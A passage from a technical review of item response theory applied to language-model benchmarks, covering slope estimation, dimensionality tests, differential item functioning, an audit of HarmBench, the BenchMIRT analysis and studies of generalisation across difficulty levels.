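Predictions for new models are better evidence. The study also calibrated the examples on 75% of the models and tested them on the rest, over 20 random splits. On three benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen examples predicted the full score with 18–34% less error than ten random ones. With 50 examples, random selection did at least as well as adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks. These results may overstate accuracy for new models, because 36 of the 192 models came from Alibaba's Qwen family, and a random split puts closely related models in both the calibration and test groups.

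Exaggerated slopes matter most when an analyst selects examples by Fisher information, which depends on the square of discrimination. Estimating a slope at twice its true value overstates the example's peak information fourfold. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that a few examples with high discrimination dominate the total information on AIR-Bench 2024, SafetyBench and WMDP-Bio. Selection by information on those benchmarks therefore relies on the estimates most likely to be exaggerated.

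Selection can also bias scores for reasons largely unrelated to estimation error. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) selected MMLU questions by their information under the 2PL, and accuracy on them was about 8 points higher than on the full benchmark. After a refit on 80% of the models, the gap for the held-out models was 10 points. Most of this gap was thus present before the refit, because the selection favoured questions on which models score well.

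### An early test with weaker and stronger models

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, tested whether discrimination carries over to better models. They used 70 language models and measured an example's discrimination as the correlation between a model's success on it and the model's overall score. When they split the models at random, the values from the two groups agreed fairly well. When they held out the 14 best models, examples with high discrimination among the weaker models often didn't discriminate well among the best ones. All the stronger models solved some of the examples that had separated the weaker ones. There were also examples that no weaker model solved, which gave them zero discrimination in that group, but that separated the stronger models.

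Madaan and colleagues then removed up to 20% of the examples, starting with those of lowest discrimination. This made scores slightly more precise and made them rise slightly more steadily during training, but it also shifted the models' accuracy. They concluded that item analysis was of little use for reducing noise in language-model benchmarks.

They also tested the 100-example subsets that Polo and colleagues had chosen with IRT. The subsets estimated average scores fairly well but were worse for comparing models. On HellaSwag, the scores of ten training runs that differed only in random seed had a standard deviation of 0.21 points on the full benchmark and 2.06 on the subset. Among the 14 best models, a refined version of the method reversed 31% of pairwise comparisons. But any 100 examples would give noisier scores than HellaSwag's full 10,042. Because the subsets were compared with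 the full benchmarks rather than with 100 random examples, the results are stronger evidence against small subsets than against IRT.

A few weak models can give an example a strongly negative discrimination. The lowest value on HellaSwag was −0.637, for a question about what a woman does while friends put cream on a man's sunburn. Only four of the 70 models (5.7%) chose the ending marked correct. A correlation of −0.637 implies that these four scored on average about 2.6 standard deviations below the mean, and they may have been guessing. Without them, no model would have chosen that ending, and the question's discrimination would be undefined.

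A broader pattern on HellaSwag is less likely to be due to chance. Examples with low discrimination tended to have short prompts without "[header]" tags. HellaSwag combines video captions with passages from how-to articles, and the tags come from the articles, so the low-discrimination examples are probably mainly captions. Madaan and colleagues found no clear pattern on most other benchmarks.

### How scores age

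Holding out the best models imitates what happens as models improve. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam was 8% when Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 74.2% with tools in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. If all the questions followed the 1PL and were equally difficult, this would be a gain of 3.5 units of ability. If their difficulty varied, the estimated gain would be larger, though tools account for some of it.

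As a benchmark ages and models improve, it can become more informative before it becomes less so. Under the 1PL, a question provides 0.07 units of Fisher information about the best model when that model has an 8% chance of solving it, 0.19 units when the chance is 74%, and only 0.02 when it is 98%.

How fast this happens depends partly on the spread of difficulty. Questions of similar difficulty become solvable at about the same time. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) fitted one ability scale to several datasets and found that difficulty was higher and more varied in Wordle Arena, a word-game benchmark, than in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The paper suggests that GPQA may soon change from hard to saturated, while Wordle Arena will stay challenging for longer.

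Converting old values to a new scale corrects for this kind of ageing as long as the success curves stay the same. They change if, for instance, later models have seen the answers in training. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion*, the final chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, uses the term "item parameter drift" for difficulties that have become stale. An analyst can check for drift by fitting the old and new pools separately and converting one scale to the other. Most examples should then have about the same difficulty in both fits, and any whose difficulty still differs need a closer look.

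A model's answers can change over time under the same name. In the AI Security Institute study, one model accessed through an online service gave different results on 33.6% of TruthfulQA examples after two months, whereas ordinary variation would explain differences on about 2%. Analysts who want to refit later should keep the original answers and their dates.

### Checks before using the scores

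A good first check is a split-half test, in which an analyst estimates the scores separately from each half of the models and reports both the correlation across all examples and how much the extreme values shrink. The correlation can be high even when the top 25 examples change almost completely. A second split, with older or weaker models in one half, tests whether the values are likely to hold as models improve.

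The next check is to leave out one developer's models at a time and see which examples enter or leave each slice. Stable slices don't prove that the remaining models are independent, since Kim and colleagues found that models from different developers also share errors. Another check is to look for duplicate models. Two catalogue entries in the AI Security Institute study were probably the same model under two names, because they differed from each other on 8.0–9.4% of examples, while each differed from its own earlier answers on 10.0–10.2%.

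Every difficulty and discrimination estimate should come with an interval. The analyst can draw models from the pool at random with replacement, refit many times, and report the middle 90% of the values for each example. This resampling gave accurate standard errors in the simulations in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, but the simulated models were independent. When models are related, drawing whole families is safer, because treating related models as independent makes the intervals too narrow. The same refits show how often each example falls in a slice. An example that is among the 25 most discriminating in only 40% of the refits is there mostly by luck.

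## Several abilities inside one dataset

An example can pass all of these checks and still share a slice with examples that test a different ability. Its difficulty and discrimination describe how it behaves on one scale, but don't show which ability it needs. Suppose models differ in two unrelated abilities, and half the examples in a dataset are like F, which depends only on the first ability, while half are like G, which depends only on the second.

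| Model's two abilities | Chance on F | Chance on G | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and −2 | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| 0 and 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| −2 and 2 | 5% | 95% | 50% |

If both abilities have the same distribution in the pool, F and G have the same error rate, 1PL difficulty and item-rest correlation. A band of medium-difficulty examples would contain both kinds, and accuracy within that band wouldn't distinguish the three models. To separate F from G, an analyst needs a formula with more than one ability, or a comparison between groups of models.

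### A formula with several abilities

Multidimensional IRT gives each model several abilities, $\theta_{i1}$ to $\theta_{id}$, and gives each example a separate discrimination for each one. The multidimensional 2PL is

$$P(Y_{ij}=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(\sum_{k=1}^{d}a_{jk}\theta_{ik}+\beta_j\right)}}$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the intercept, as in the one-ability 2PL. If $a_{jk}$ is zero, example $j$ doesn't depend on ability $k$. In the table, F has discriminations of 1.5 and 0, G has 0 and 1.5, and both intercepts are 0.

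With two abilities, the models with a 50% chance of solving an example lie along a line, so the example no longer has a single difficulty. The formula also lets one ability make up for another. If an example has a discrimination of 1 on both abilities and an intercept of 0, a model with abilities 3 and −3 has a 50% chance of solving it. This is implausible for an example that needs both abilities, such as a physics problem in an unfamiliar language.

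In exploratory fitting, the analyst doesn't say in advance which examples belong together:

1. Choose a number of dimensions.
2. Let every example depend on every dimension, and estimate all the abilities, discriminations and intercepts.
3. Repeat with other numbers of dimensions, and compare how well each fit predicts held-out answers.
4. Rotate the axes so that each example depends on as few dimensions as possible, then read the examples to work out what each dimension might be.

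The last step is needed because different axes can give identical predictions. An analyst could replace the two abilities in the table with their sum and difference, each divided by $\sqrt2$. F would then have a discrimination of 1.06 on both axes, and G would have 1.06 and −1.06. The first version describes two separate skills, while the second describes a general ability and a tendency to do better on one kind of example.

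More data doesn't settle the choice of rotation. *Joint Maximum Likelihood Estimation for High-dimensional Exploratory Item Response Analysis* (2017) proves that its estimates converge on the true discriminations as the numbers of test-takers and examples both grow, but only up to a rotation. Analysts therefore choose a rotation by convention. *Multidimensional Item Response Theory under General Latent Distributions* (2026) uses promax, which favours simple patterns and allows the abilities to be correlated.

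Confirmatory fitting starts from a hypothesis about the examples:

1. Assign each example to an ability before looking at the answers, for instance by its label.
2. Set its discriminations on all other abilities to zero.
3. Estimate the remaining values and the correlations between the abilities.
4. Compare the predictions with those of a one-dimensional fit. If two abilities correlate at nearly 1, they are practically interchangeable.

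This design assumes that each example draws on only one ability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* makes the same assumption. It found three factors across its eight benchmarks (refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm), and it warns that an example rewarding both harm avoidance and truthfulness would mix the two in its benchmark's ability estimate.

### The eigenvalue check

Before fitting any of these formulas, an analyst can check whether a single ability is plausible. The usual method is parallel analysis, which compares the correlations between examples with those in random data:

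1. Calculate the correlation between each pair of examples across the models. Leave out examples that every model solved or failed.
2. Calculate the eigenvalues of this table of correlations and sort them from largest to smallest. Each one measures how much of the variation in the answers a single pattern accounts for, and together they add up to the number of examples.
3. Generate many random response matrices of the same size, with the same success rate for each example but no relationship between examples, and calculate their eigenvalues.
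4. Count how many of the real eigenvalues exceed the random ones of the same rank.

One large eigenvalue above the random level suggests one dominant ability, and several suggest more than one. The cutoff can be the average of the eigenvalues from random data or their 95th percentile. According to *Determining the Number of Attributes in Cognitive Diagnosis Modeling*, recent simulation studies found no difference between the two.

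The number of factors indicated can depend a good deal on how the analyst generates the random data. *Searching for G* reanalysed a reasoning test taken by people. Factor analysis indicated five factors when the comparison data were random normal numbers, and no more than three when they were resampled from the real answers.

Differences in difficulty between examples can also produce extra eigenvalues. Suppose a single ability fully determines which examples each model solves. An example that 90% of models solve and one that 10% solve will still correlate at only 0.11, because most models that solve the first fail the second. Easy examples then correlate mainly with other easy ones and hard examples with other hard ones, which can look like a second ability. Random data with independent answers don't reproduce this effect.

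Tetrachoric correlations are meant to remove the effect of differences in question difficulty, but estimating them requires many models. Sharma and colleagues estimated them for 428 questions from 29 models and found that they were mathematically inconsistent with one another, which would have made a confirmatory factor analysis invalid. They instead compared a measure of dimensionality in their data with its values in datasets simulated from the difficulties and discriminations of their one-dimensional fit. This comparison is better because it accounts for the correlations that a single ability would produce.

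### Differential item functioning

The eigenvalue check uses only the response matrix. Another test of whether a dataset measures a single ability also uses information about the models, such as who developed them. It checks for differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when equally able models from different groups have different chances of answering the same example correctly. A difference in the groups' average ability is not DIF, since one developer's models may do better on every example simply because they are stronger.

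Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, a review of the methods, write the difference between two groups as

$$\Delta_j(\theta)=\delta_j+\gamma_j\theta$$

where $\Delta_j$ is the difference in log-odds, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, between models of the same ability $\theta$. If $\gamma_j$ is zero, one group has the same advantage at every ability, which is called uniform DIF. Otherwise, the advantage changes with ability.

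The Mantel-Haenszel test is a common way to look for uniform DIF:

1. Estimate each model's ability and sort the models into bands.
2. In each band $s$, count the passes $A_s$ and failures $B_s$ in one group, the passes $C_s$ and failures $D_s$ in the other, and the total $N_s$.
3. Combine the bands into one odds ratio:

$$\hat\alpha=\frac{\sum_s A_sD_s/N_s}{\sum_s B_sC_s/N_s}$$

4. Flag the example if the ratio is further from 1 than chance would explain.

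Suppose 8 of 10 stronger models in the first group pass an example, compared with 5 of 10 in the second. Among the weaker models, 5 of 10 in the first group and 2 of 10 in the second pass it. The odds ratio is 4 in each ability band, and also 4 when combined across the two bands. At equal ability, models in the first group therefore have four times the odds of passing.

The test depends on how the analyst matches the models, and the analyst can't tell from the answers alone which matching is right. Wallin and Huang give an example with five questions that follow the 1PL, where the true group differences are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. If an analyst wrongly assumes that the fifth question is free of DIF and uses it to align the groups, the estimated differences become −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0, and the second group's estimated ability rises by 0.8. Both versions predict the same answers, because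 a shift shared by every question can always be counted as a difference in ability.

Matching models on a single score can also create flags when the examples require two abilities. Suppose one developer's models have abilities 1 and −1 in the invented dataset above, and another's have −1 and 1. Their expected accuracies are the same, but their chances of answering an F correctly are 82% and 18%. A test that matches on accuracy would flag every F and every G, even though two models with the same pair of abilities have the same chance of answering each one correctly. Matching on the first ability for F and on the second for G would remove the flags.

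### Hidden groups of models

A DIF analysis requires the analyst to know the groups beforehand, whereas mixture IRT infers them from the answers. Mixture IRT assumes that each model belongs to one of several hidden classes, and it can give each class its own difficulty for every example. The fit estimates these difficulties together with the class sizes and each model's probability of belonging to each class.

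Mixture IRT fit to Web of Lies would probably put BgGPT and Hebrew-Gemma in different classes, with the "Yes" puzzles easy in one class and hard in the other. Multidimensional IRT could describe the same answers by placing the two models at opposite ends of a second dimension. Multidimensional IRT keeps the same example values for all models and lets models vary by degree, whereas mixture IRT divides the models into types.

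Finding several classes doesn't establish DIF. Wallin and Huang show that if classes differ only in ability, the answers are indistinguishable from those of a single population with an unusual distribution of abilities. The classes can also be unstable. *A Taxonomy of Polytomous Item Response Models* (2020) notes that going from three classes to four changes all the estimates, and that it can be hard to say what the classes represent. Small model pools make the instability worse, because estimating difficulties separately for each class requires enough models in each one.

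### An audit of HarmBench

In their October 2026 audit, *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues asked whether HarmBench measures a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. They used results from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, for 81 models on 398 of the benchmark's 400 prompts. The 199 standard prompts are direct harmful requests, the 99 contextual prompts embed such a request in a longer scenario, and the 100 copyright prompts are requests for protected text. Two language models graded each response on a five-point scale, and a response passed only if both gave it full marks.

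The average pass rate was 67%. Three related datasets on the same leaderboard had pass rates between 92% and 94%, which left too little variation to analyse.

In the eigenvalue check, several eigenvalues were larger than those of random matrices with the same pass rates. The random answers were independent, so differences in difficulty may account for some of the excess. Stewart and colleagues treat the result only as a screen and rely more on predictions of held-out answers. They hid a random 20% of the answers, fitted each formula to the rest, and repeated this with five different splits.

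| Formula | Abilities | Held-out log-loss | Misfit on the training answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1PL | 1 | 0.330 | 16,200 |
| 2PL | 1 | 0.470 | 24,050 |
| 3PL | 1 | 0.322 | 15,050 |
| 2PL, exploratory | 2 | 0.287 | 12,600 |
| 2PL, exploratory | 3 | 0.284 | 12,520 |
| 1PL, by type of prompt | 3 | 0.263 | 12,600 |
| 2PL, by type of prompt | 3 | 0.258 | 11,630 |
| 2PL, by harm domain | 7 | 0.255 | 11,240 |

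The misfit in the last column is minus twice the log-likelihood, calculated here by subtracting the penalty for the number of fitted values from the audit's AIC values. As a baseline, forecasting a 67% chance of a pass for every answer would give a log-loss of about 0.63. The best one-dimensional formula, the 3PL, reached 0.322, which means it typically gave the actual outcome a probability of 72%. Separate abilities for the three types of prompt reduced the loss to 0.258, raising that probability to 77%. The improvement was similar in all five splits.

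A model with seven abilities, one for each of HarmBench's harm domains (such as cybercrime or misinformation), did about as well as one with three. The audit is therefore good evidence that one ability is too few for these answers, but it doesn't show how many there are.

The one-dimensional 2PL predicted the hidden answers far worse than the simpler 1PL. Overfitting doesn't explain this, because an overfitted model would fit the training answers well, and the 2PL fitted them much worse than the 1PL did. The 1PL is a 2PL with all slopes equal to 1, so a 2PL fit that found the best values would match the training answers at least as well. The estimation must have failed, even though Stewart and colleagues ran it from twenty starting points per split and kept the best result.

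The exploratory fits show a milder form of the same problem. A three-dimensional exploratory fit could reproduce the fit by type of prompt exactly by setting the other discriminations to zero, yet its misfit was higher. That predictions stopped improving after two dimensions is therefore weak evidence of how many abilities there are.

These failures suggest that 81 models may be too few to estimate slopes reliably for 398 examples. With the 1PL, which has no slopes to estimate, moving from one ability to three reduced the loss from 0.330 to 0.263, about as much as in the comparison that the audit emphasises. This is probably the cleanest evidence that one ability isn't enough. The 1PL with three abilities also has a better Bayesian information criterion than the 2PL with three.

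### What the three abilities might be

The estimated abilities on standard and contextual prompts correlate at 0.785. Copyright ability correlates at 0.451 with standard ability and 0.603 with contextual ability. If abilities are normally distributed, two randomly chosen models would be in opposite orders on standard and contextual prompts about 21% of the time, and on standard and copyright prompts about 35% of the time. A quarter of the HarmBench score comes from copyright prompts, so a model can move up or down the ranking for reasons only loosely related to how it handles direct harmful requests.

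Stewart and colleagues suggest that success on copyright prompts depends mostly on what a model has memorised. A model that hasn't memorised a song's lyrics can't reproduce them, whether or not it would refuse. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. One test would be to measure how much of each text a model can complete when nothing discourages it.

The audit also compared one ability with two after removing the copyright prompts, to test whether they explained the whole result. The two-ability fit again did better in every split, with an average loss of 0.278 against 0.293. This gain of 0.015 is much smaller than the 0.064 in the main comparison, so the copyright prompts probably account for most of the evidence against a single ability. The one-ability fit was again a 2PL, the formula that had failed on the full dataset. Its loss of 0.293 suggests that it worked better on this subset,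 but the audit reports no 1PL or 3PL fit on the subset to confirm this.

Better prediction doesn't prove that standard and contextual prompts need distinct abilities, and Stewart and colleagues don't claim that it does. The hidden answers came from the same models and prompts as the training answers, so anything that makes a model's results on one type of prompt resemble each other would improve the predictions, including a quirk of the graders or how a model handles long prompts. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and found evidence that local independence fails among the leaderboard's examples.

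The work of Luo and colleagues on BBH shows how such a dependence can look like an ability. Their map of the examples comes from a formula that gives each model $m$ and each example $j$ a position, $z_m$ and $w_j$, and subtracts the distance between them from the 1PL log-odds:

$$\log\frac{P_{mj}}{1-P_{mj}}=\theta_m-b_j-\lVert z_m-w_j\rVert$$

On this map, the 250 examples of a navigation task split into two groups by correct answer, 145 with "No" and 105 with "Yes". An analyst might have mistaken the groups for two kinds of spatial reasoning. Luo and colleagues then estimated how much each model gained or lost on particular answers. When they removed this effect from the scores, two models whose totals differed by only 14 examples moved hundreds of places in the ranking, in opposite directions.

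HarmBench has no fixed answers to favour, but its scoring could have a similar effect. For instance, the two graders may be stricter about reproduced text than about advice. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that HarmBench's original classifier might produce a different structure. Regrading the responses with that classifier would test this. Holding out whole families of models would also help, because the pool contains closely related models, such as Claude Opus 4 with and without extended thinking.

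### Differences between developers

The audit's DIF analysis compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models, which had similar average pass rates (86.6% and 88.9%). Stewart and colleagues sorted the models into three ability bands and calculated the Mantel-Haenszel ratio for each prompt. To set the cutoff, they simulated 5,000 response matrices without DIF and recorded the most extreme ratio in each. They flagged a prompt if its ratio exceeded the 95th percentile of those extremes. They also counted flags with a looser cutoff, which each prompt would exceed 5% of the time by chance.

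| OpenAI against Anthropic | Flags, strict cutoff | Flags, looser cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Matched on the single HarmBench ability | 13 | 94 |
| Matched on the ability for the prompt's own type | 1 | 50 |
| Expected by chance | fewer than 1 | about 20 |

The fall from 13 flags to 1 is expected if the two developers' models have different strengths across the three types. Models matched on a single score then aren't equally able on the type in question, as in the example with F and G. A logistic regression that used the ability estimates without sorting them into bands gave a similar result, with flags falling from 17 to 2.

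At the looser cutoff, matching within type roughly halved the number of flags, but 50 is still two and a half times the number expected by chance. Some differences between the developers may therefore remain within the types. When Stewart and colleagues matched models within harm domains instead, 2 of the 67 cybercrime prompts exceeded the strict cutoff.

Matching within type can also hide real differences between developers. Suppose one developer trains its models to refuse copyright requests more strictly. Their chances of refusing rise on all 100 copyright prompts, and the analysis attributes the increase to copyright ability, just as a wrong choice of reference question made a difference look like one in ability in Wallin and Huang's example. The analysis flags no prompts, and the difference would appear in each group's average copyright ability instead. A DIF analysis within a type can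 find only prompts that depart from the developer's general pattern on that type.

The counts before matching within type are also uncertain. The simulations treat models from the same developer as independent, which can produce too many flags. If the single ability came from the failed 2PL, poor matching may have added more flags.

The audit also compared 48 closed models with 33 open ones. Their average pass rates were 77.6% and 50.7%, but no prompt exceeded the strict cutoff under any matching method. Most of the gap therefore seems to be a general difference in ability.

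### BenchMIRT

*BenchMIRT*, released in September 2026 by the non-profit research institute Ai2, applies multidimensional IRT jointly to 16 benchmarks, six on general reasoning and ten on safety. It uses the results of 100 language models on more than 34,000 questions. The fit used no information about what each benchmark was meant to measure. It produced two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning based on which questions depended on each.

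Ai2 found the same two dimensions each time it repeated the analysis from scratch. This is reassuring after the failed fits in the HarmBench audit, but a collection with several coding or translation benchmarks might have produced other dimensions. The direction of each dimension is arbitrary, as it is with a single ability, and in one of Ai2's fits a lower value on the safety dimension meant a safer model.

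Both analyses found that HarmBench's copyright prompts differ from the rest. The audit estimated a separate copyright ability that correlated only moderately with the other two, and Ai2 found that copyright prompts were much less aligned with safety than the other prompts. Their agreement is some evidence of a real difference because only the audit assigned the prompts to types in advance.

Ai2 found that standard and contextual prompts both align mainly with the safety dimension, while the audit predicted answers better with a separate ability for each. These results are compatible because Ai2's two dimensions had to describe 16 benchmarks, and a distinction among about 300 HarmBench prompts would hardly affect a fit to 34,000 questions. Two abilities that correlate at 0.785 would easily merge into one broad safety dimension. Fitting more dimensions to Ai2's data could show whether the contextual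 prompts separate from the standard ones.

Combining standard and contextual prompts may be reasonable for a rough comparison of how safe models are. But the contextual score is more relevant for choosing a model that will process long documents, some of which may contain harmful requests, and the ranking on standard prompts could be misleading.

WildJailbreak contains two kinds of prompt whose scores should not be averaged together. Some are harmful requests written to get around a model's safeguards, and others are harmless requests that test whether a model refuses too often. If there were equal numbers of each, a model that refuses everything and a model that refuses nothing would both score 50%, despite failing on opposite kinds of prompt. Ai2 found that the harmful prompts were more closely associated with safety and the harmless ones with general reasoning. Perhaps a model needs to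 understand a harmless request well to see that it is harmless.

BBQ, a test of social bias commonly counted as a safety benchmark, aligned much more strongly with general reasoning. One of its questions involves a grandfather and grandson trying to book a ride. To avoid the stereotype about age, a model must keep track of who did what and notice what the text leaves open. A low score can therefore result from poor reading as well as bias. The association with reasoning doesn't rule out bias, because a weaker model may fall back on stereotypes when it can't follow the text.

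WMDP tests dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Ai2 counts a refusal or a wrong answer as the desired response, so knowing more lowers a model's score. Models with stronger general reasoning scored lower. On a scale that mostly measures general reasoning, these questions would therefore have negative discrimination even if every answer key were correct.

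## Which subgroups are hard to generalise to

An example is hard if most models fail it, and hard to generalise to if training on other examples doesn't help models answer it. Difficulty, discrimination and the number of abilities all describe how existing models answer, so they don't show whether more training would help with the examples those models fail.

Hard examples can be easy to generalise to. If most models fail a set of questions only because the answers need an unusual format, training on a few of them may be enough to correct the answers to the rest. By contrast, a question about where a minor composer was born is only moderately hard if half the models in a pool answer it correctly, but training on other questions will hardly help the other half. An ordinary response matrix can't distinguish these cases, because nobody controlled what the models had trained on.

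### Success on examples left out of training

In *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers on random parts of a dataset and tested them on the images left out. They define the consistency profile of an example with input $x$ and label $y$ as

$$C_n(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_D\big[P(f(x;D)=y)\big]$$

Here $D$ is a random training set of $n$ examples that excludes the example being scored, and $f(x;D)$ is the label predicted by a network trained on $D$. The consistency score, or C-score, is the average of the profile over different values of $n$. The CIFAR-10 scores come from training sets of between 10% and 90% of the images, with 2,000 networks trained at each size. Each network was tested on every image outside its training set, which kept the number of networks manageable.

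At any one training-set size, an example's consistency profile is one minus its error rate across networks that differ in their training data and never saw the example. The profile also shows the effect of more data, which a single error rate can't. For example, two images can both have a C-score of 0.5 even though, as the training set grows, success rises steadily from 10% to 90% on the first and stays at 50% on the second. More data of the same kind helps only with the first image.

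The images with the lowest C-scores included mislabelled, ambiguous and unusual ones, such as a fallen bottle. Networks sometimes did worse than chance on such images even when trained on 90% of the data, and with more data they became more likely to give the ambiguous ones the wrong label. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues compare this to children who start saying "goed" once they have learnt the rule for regular verbs.

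Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measure how much a network needs to see an example itself:

$$\text{mem}(i)=P(\text{right}\mid i\text{ in training set})-P(\text{right}\mid i\text{ left out})$$

Networks usually fit nearly all their training examples, so the first term is close to 1 and an example's memorisation score is close to the networks' error rate on it when it is left out of training. About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4%, compared with 2.6% for a random set of the same size.

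Both scores group rare but correctly labelled examples with mislabelled ones, because a network can't predict either kind from the rest of the data. Feldman and Zhang could tell some of them apart by checking whether a memorised training image helped with any test image. In ImageNet, they found 1,641 pairs of a memorised training image and a test image of the same class where including the training image raised the chance of classifying the test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points. These pairs included 1,462 test images (2.9% of the test set), of which 1,298 appeared in only one pair. A mislabelled image would rarely help this much, so most of these training images probably represent rare subgroups.

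Repeating this for a large language model would take thousands of training runs. More recent studies instead take a trained model and train it further (fine-tune it) on one group of examples at a time.

### Fine-tuning on one level of difficulty

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, from November 2025, used IRT to form the groups:

1. It collected the answers of more than 4,000 models per dataset from a public leaderboard, and fitted a 1PL to each of six datasets separately.
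2. It sorted each dataset by difficulty and cut it into ten bins of equal size.
3. It fine-tuned a language model on one bin, training it to reproduce the given answers.
4. It tested the model on the other nine bins and subtracted the model's score on each bin before fine-tuning.
5. It repeated this for every bin and for seven models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

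| Dataset | Models in the 1PL fit | Examples per bin | Margin of error for a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 4,433 | 76 | ±10 points |
| ARC | 5,611 | 117 | ±8 points |
| GSM8K | 5,870 | 132 | ±8 points |
| MATH | 4,437 | 132 | ±8 points |
| BBH | 4,354 | 525 | ±4 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 4,359 | 1,203 | ±3 points |

MuSR consists of questions about long stories, such as murder mysteries. The margins in the last column are rough 95% ones for one model on one bin, calculated as $1.96\sqrt{0.2/n}$, assuming that fine-tuning changes whether the model is right on a fifth of the $n$ questions.

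Gains were largest in neighbouring bins and shrank, sometimes into losses, as the difference in difficulty grew. After training on the easiest bin of MMLU-Pro, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on nearby easy bins, but its results quickly worsened from the middle of the scale upwards. On BBH, training on the hardest bins made it worse at easy questions. On ARC, it gained almost nothing, whichever bin it trained on. On GSM8K, the Qwen models generalised moderately well across bins, while the Llama models mostly didn't.

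Sorting the questions by error rate would have produced practically the same ten bins as IRT, because a 1PL model fitted to complete answers ranks questions in the same order as their error rates. The findings therefore apply equally to slices by error rate, although the study presents IRT as an improvement on average accuracy because IRT estimates the models' abilities along with the questions' difficulties. The large number of models makes the bins stable. Refitting with a random quarter of them gave nearly the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.998.

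### Questions that are hard for people

The same study compared its difficulty estimates with measures based on human judgement or on the text of a question. The highest rank correlations were 0.56, for answer length in MATH, and 0.49, for the number of reasoning steps in GSM8K. The 0.56 is less certain, because a figure caption in the paper doesn't list it among the moderate correlations. Neither measure predicted difficulty consistently across datasets. The correlation with difficulty was −0.08 for the number of reasoning steps in MATH and −0.28 for answer length in MMLU-Pro, where questions with longer answers tended to be easier for the models.

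The study used only the hardest of MATH's five official levels, and this narrow range may have weakened the correlation with reasoning steps. But correlations with human measures were also weak in most of the other datasets.

One high-school question from the hardest tenth of MMLU-Pro asks for the smallest sample that gives a pollster a 2.5% margin of error. The usual formula gives 1,536.64, and the ten options include both 1,536 and 1,537. The correct answer is 1,537, since a smaller sample would push the margin above 2.5%. Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B both failed the question. They may have rounded down, or the answer key may be wrong, but either way the difficulty would not come from the statistics.

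### How far the bin results can be trusted

A true gain of five points on MuSR would usually be hard to distinguish from noise, so a null result there is weak evidence that training on one bin doesn't help with another. MuSR's training sets were also small, with 76 examples per bin. That is not much more than in two other datasets, which had fewer than 55 per bin and were left out of the study because the models showed no clear sign of learning from them. MMLU-Pro provides much stronger evidence. The overall pattern is also more reliable than any single result because it recurred across the seven models.

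Some of the small gains may have other causes. A model that already answers nearly every question in an easy bin correctly has little room to improve there, though it can still get worse. The study also has no results for unseen questions from the bin a model trained on, or for models trained on a random mixture of the same size. Without these results, it's hard to tell how much of a loss comes from the difference in difficulty and how much from fine-tuning itself.

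On BBH, difficulty is confounded with task type. One of its easiest examples is to evaluate "( not True ) and True and False". If logic puzzles like this fill the easy bins and other tasks fill the hard ones, poor generalisation between the bins may only mean that training on one task doesn't help with another. An experimenter could avoid this by binning examples by difficulty within each task.

The training texts may also have differed between bins. Fine-tuning on MATH's own solutions lowered every model's scores, so the study replaced them with the models' own correct solutions where these were available. Models presumably solved fewer of the hardest problems correctly, so the hardest bins would have kept more of MATH's solutions.

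The 1PL also doesn't model differences in discrimination, so the hardest bin can contain questions that need a rare skill alongside questions with wrong answer keys. Training on correctly labelled questions won't help a model match a wrong key, and training on wrong keys can teach it mistakes. The study checked samples from the hardest bins and found no systematic mislabelling. In GSM8K it found five wrong labels, less than 4% of the bin. That seems low, because earlier reviewers of GSM8K found invalid questions at a rate that would put about 12 in even an average bin. Those reviewers may have counted ambiguous questions that the study didn't count as mislabelled.

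Formulas with more parameters were unstable in this study. For example, adding a guessing floor made some easy questions look hard. But with over 4,000 models, item-rest correlations would be precise. An experimenter could use them to split the hardest bin into questions that strong models tend to solve and questions that they don't, then train on each group separately. If the losses came mainly from the second group, faulty questions would be a more likely cause than difficulty.

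### Why easy training data can look sufficient

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, had reached a much more optimistic conclusion. They measured accuracy on hard test questions after training on easy questions, on hard questions or on none, and calculated

$$\text{Supervision Gap Recovered}=\frac{\text{Easy}-\text{None}}{\text{Hard}-\text{None}}$$

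"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks" measured how much of the improvement on hard test questions from training on hard data could be achieved by training on easy data instead. For Llama-2-70b, this was usually between 70% and 100%. Easy data could even be better if hard questions cost twice as much to label or had twice as many wrong labels.

This conflicts with the bin results less than it seems to. Suppose a model gets 50% of the hard questions right without training, and 52% after training on either easy or hard questions. Training on easy questions then recovers 100% of the gap, but the gain is only two points, which would count as limited generalisation in the bin experiment. The share of the gap recovered can't be calculated for the bin experiment, because it has no scores on unseen questions from the training bin.

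The studies also define "easy" differently. Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures, such as school grade. In ARC, they counted questions for grades 3 to 5 as easy and those for grade 8 as hard. Grade has little to do with how hard a question is for a language model, so their easy training set was probably close to a mixture of difficulties, with questions from all ten of the later study's bins. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because they report similar results for a measure based on the loss of smaller models.

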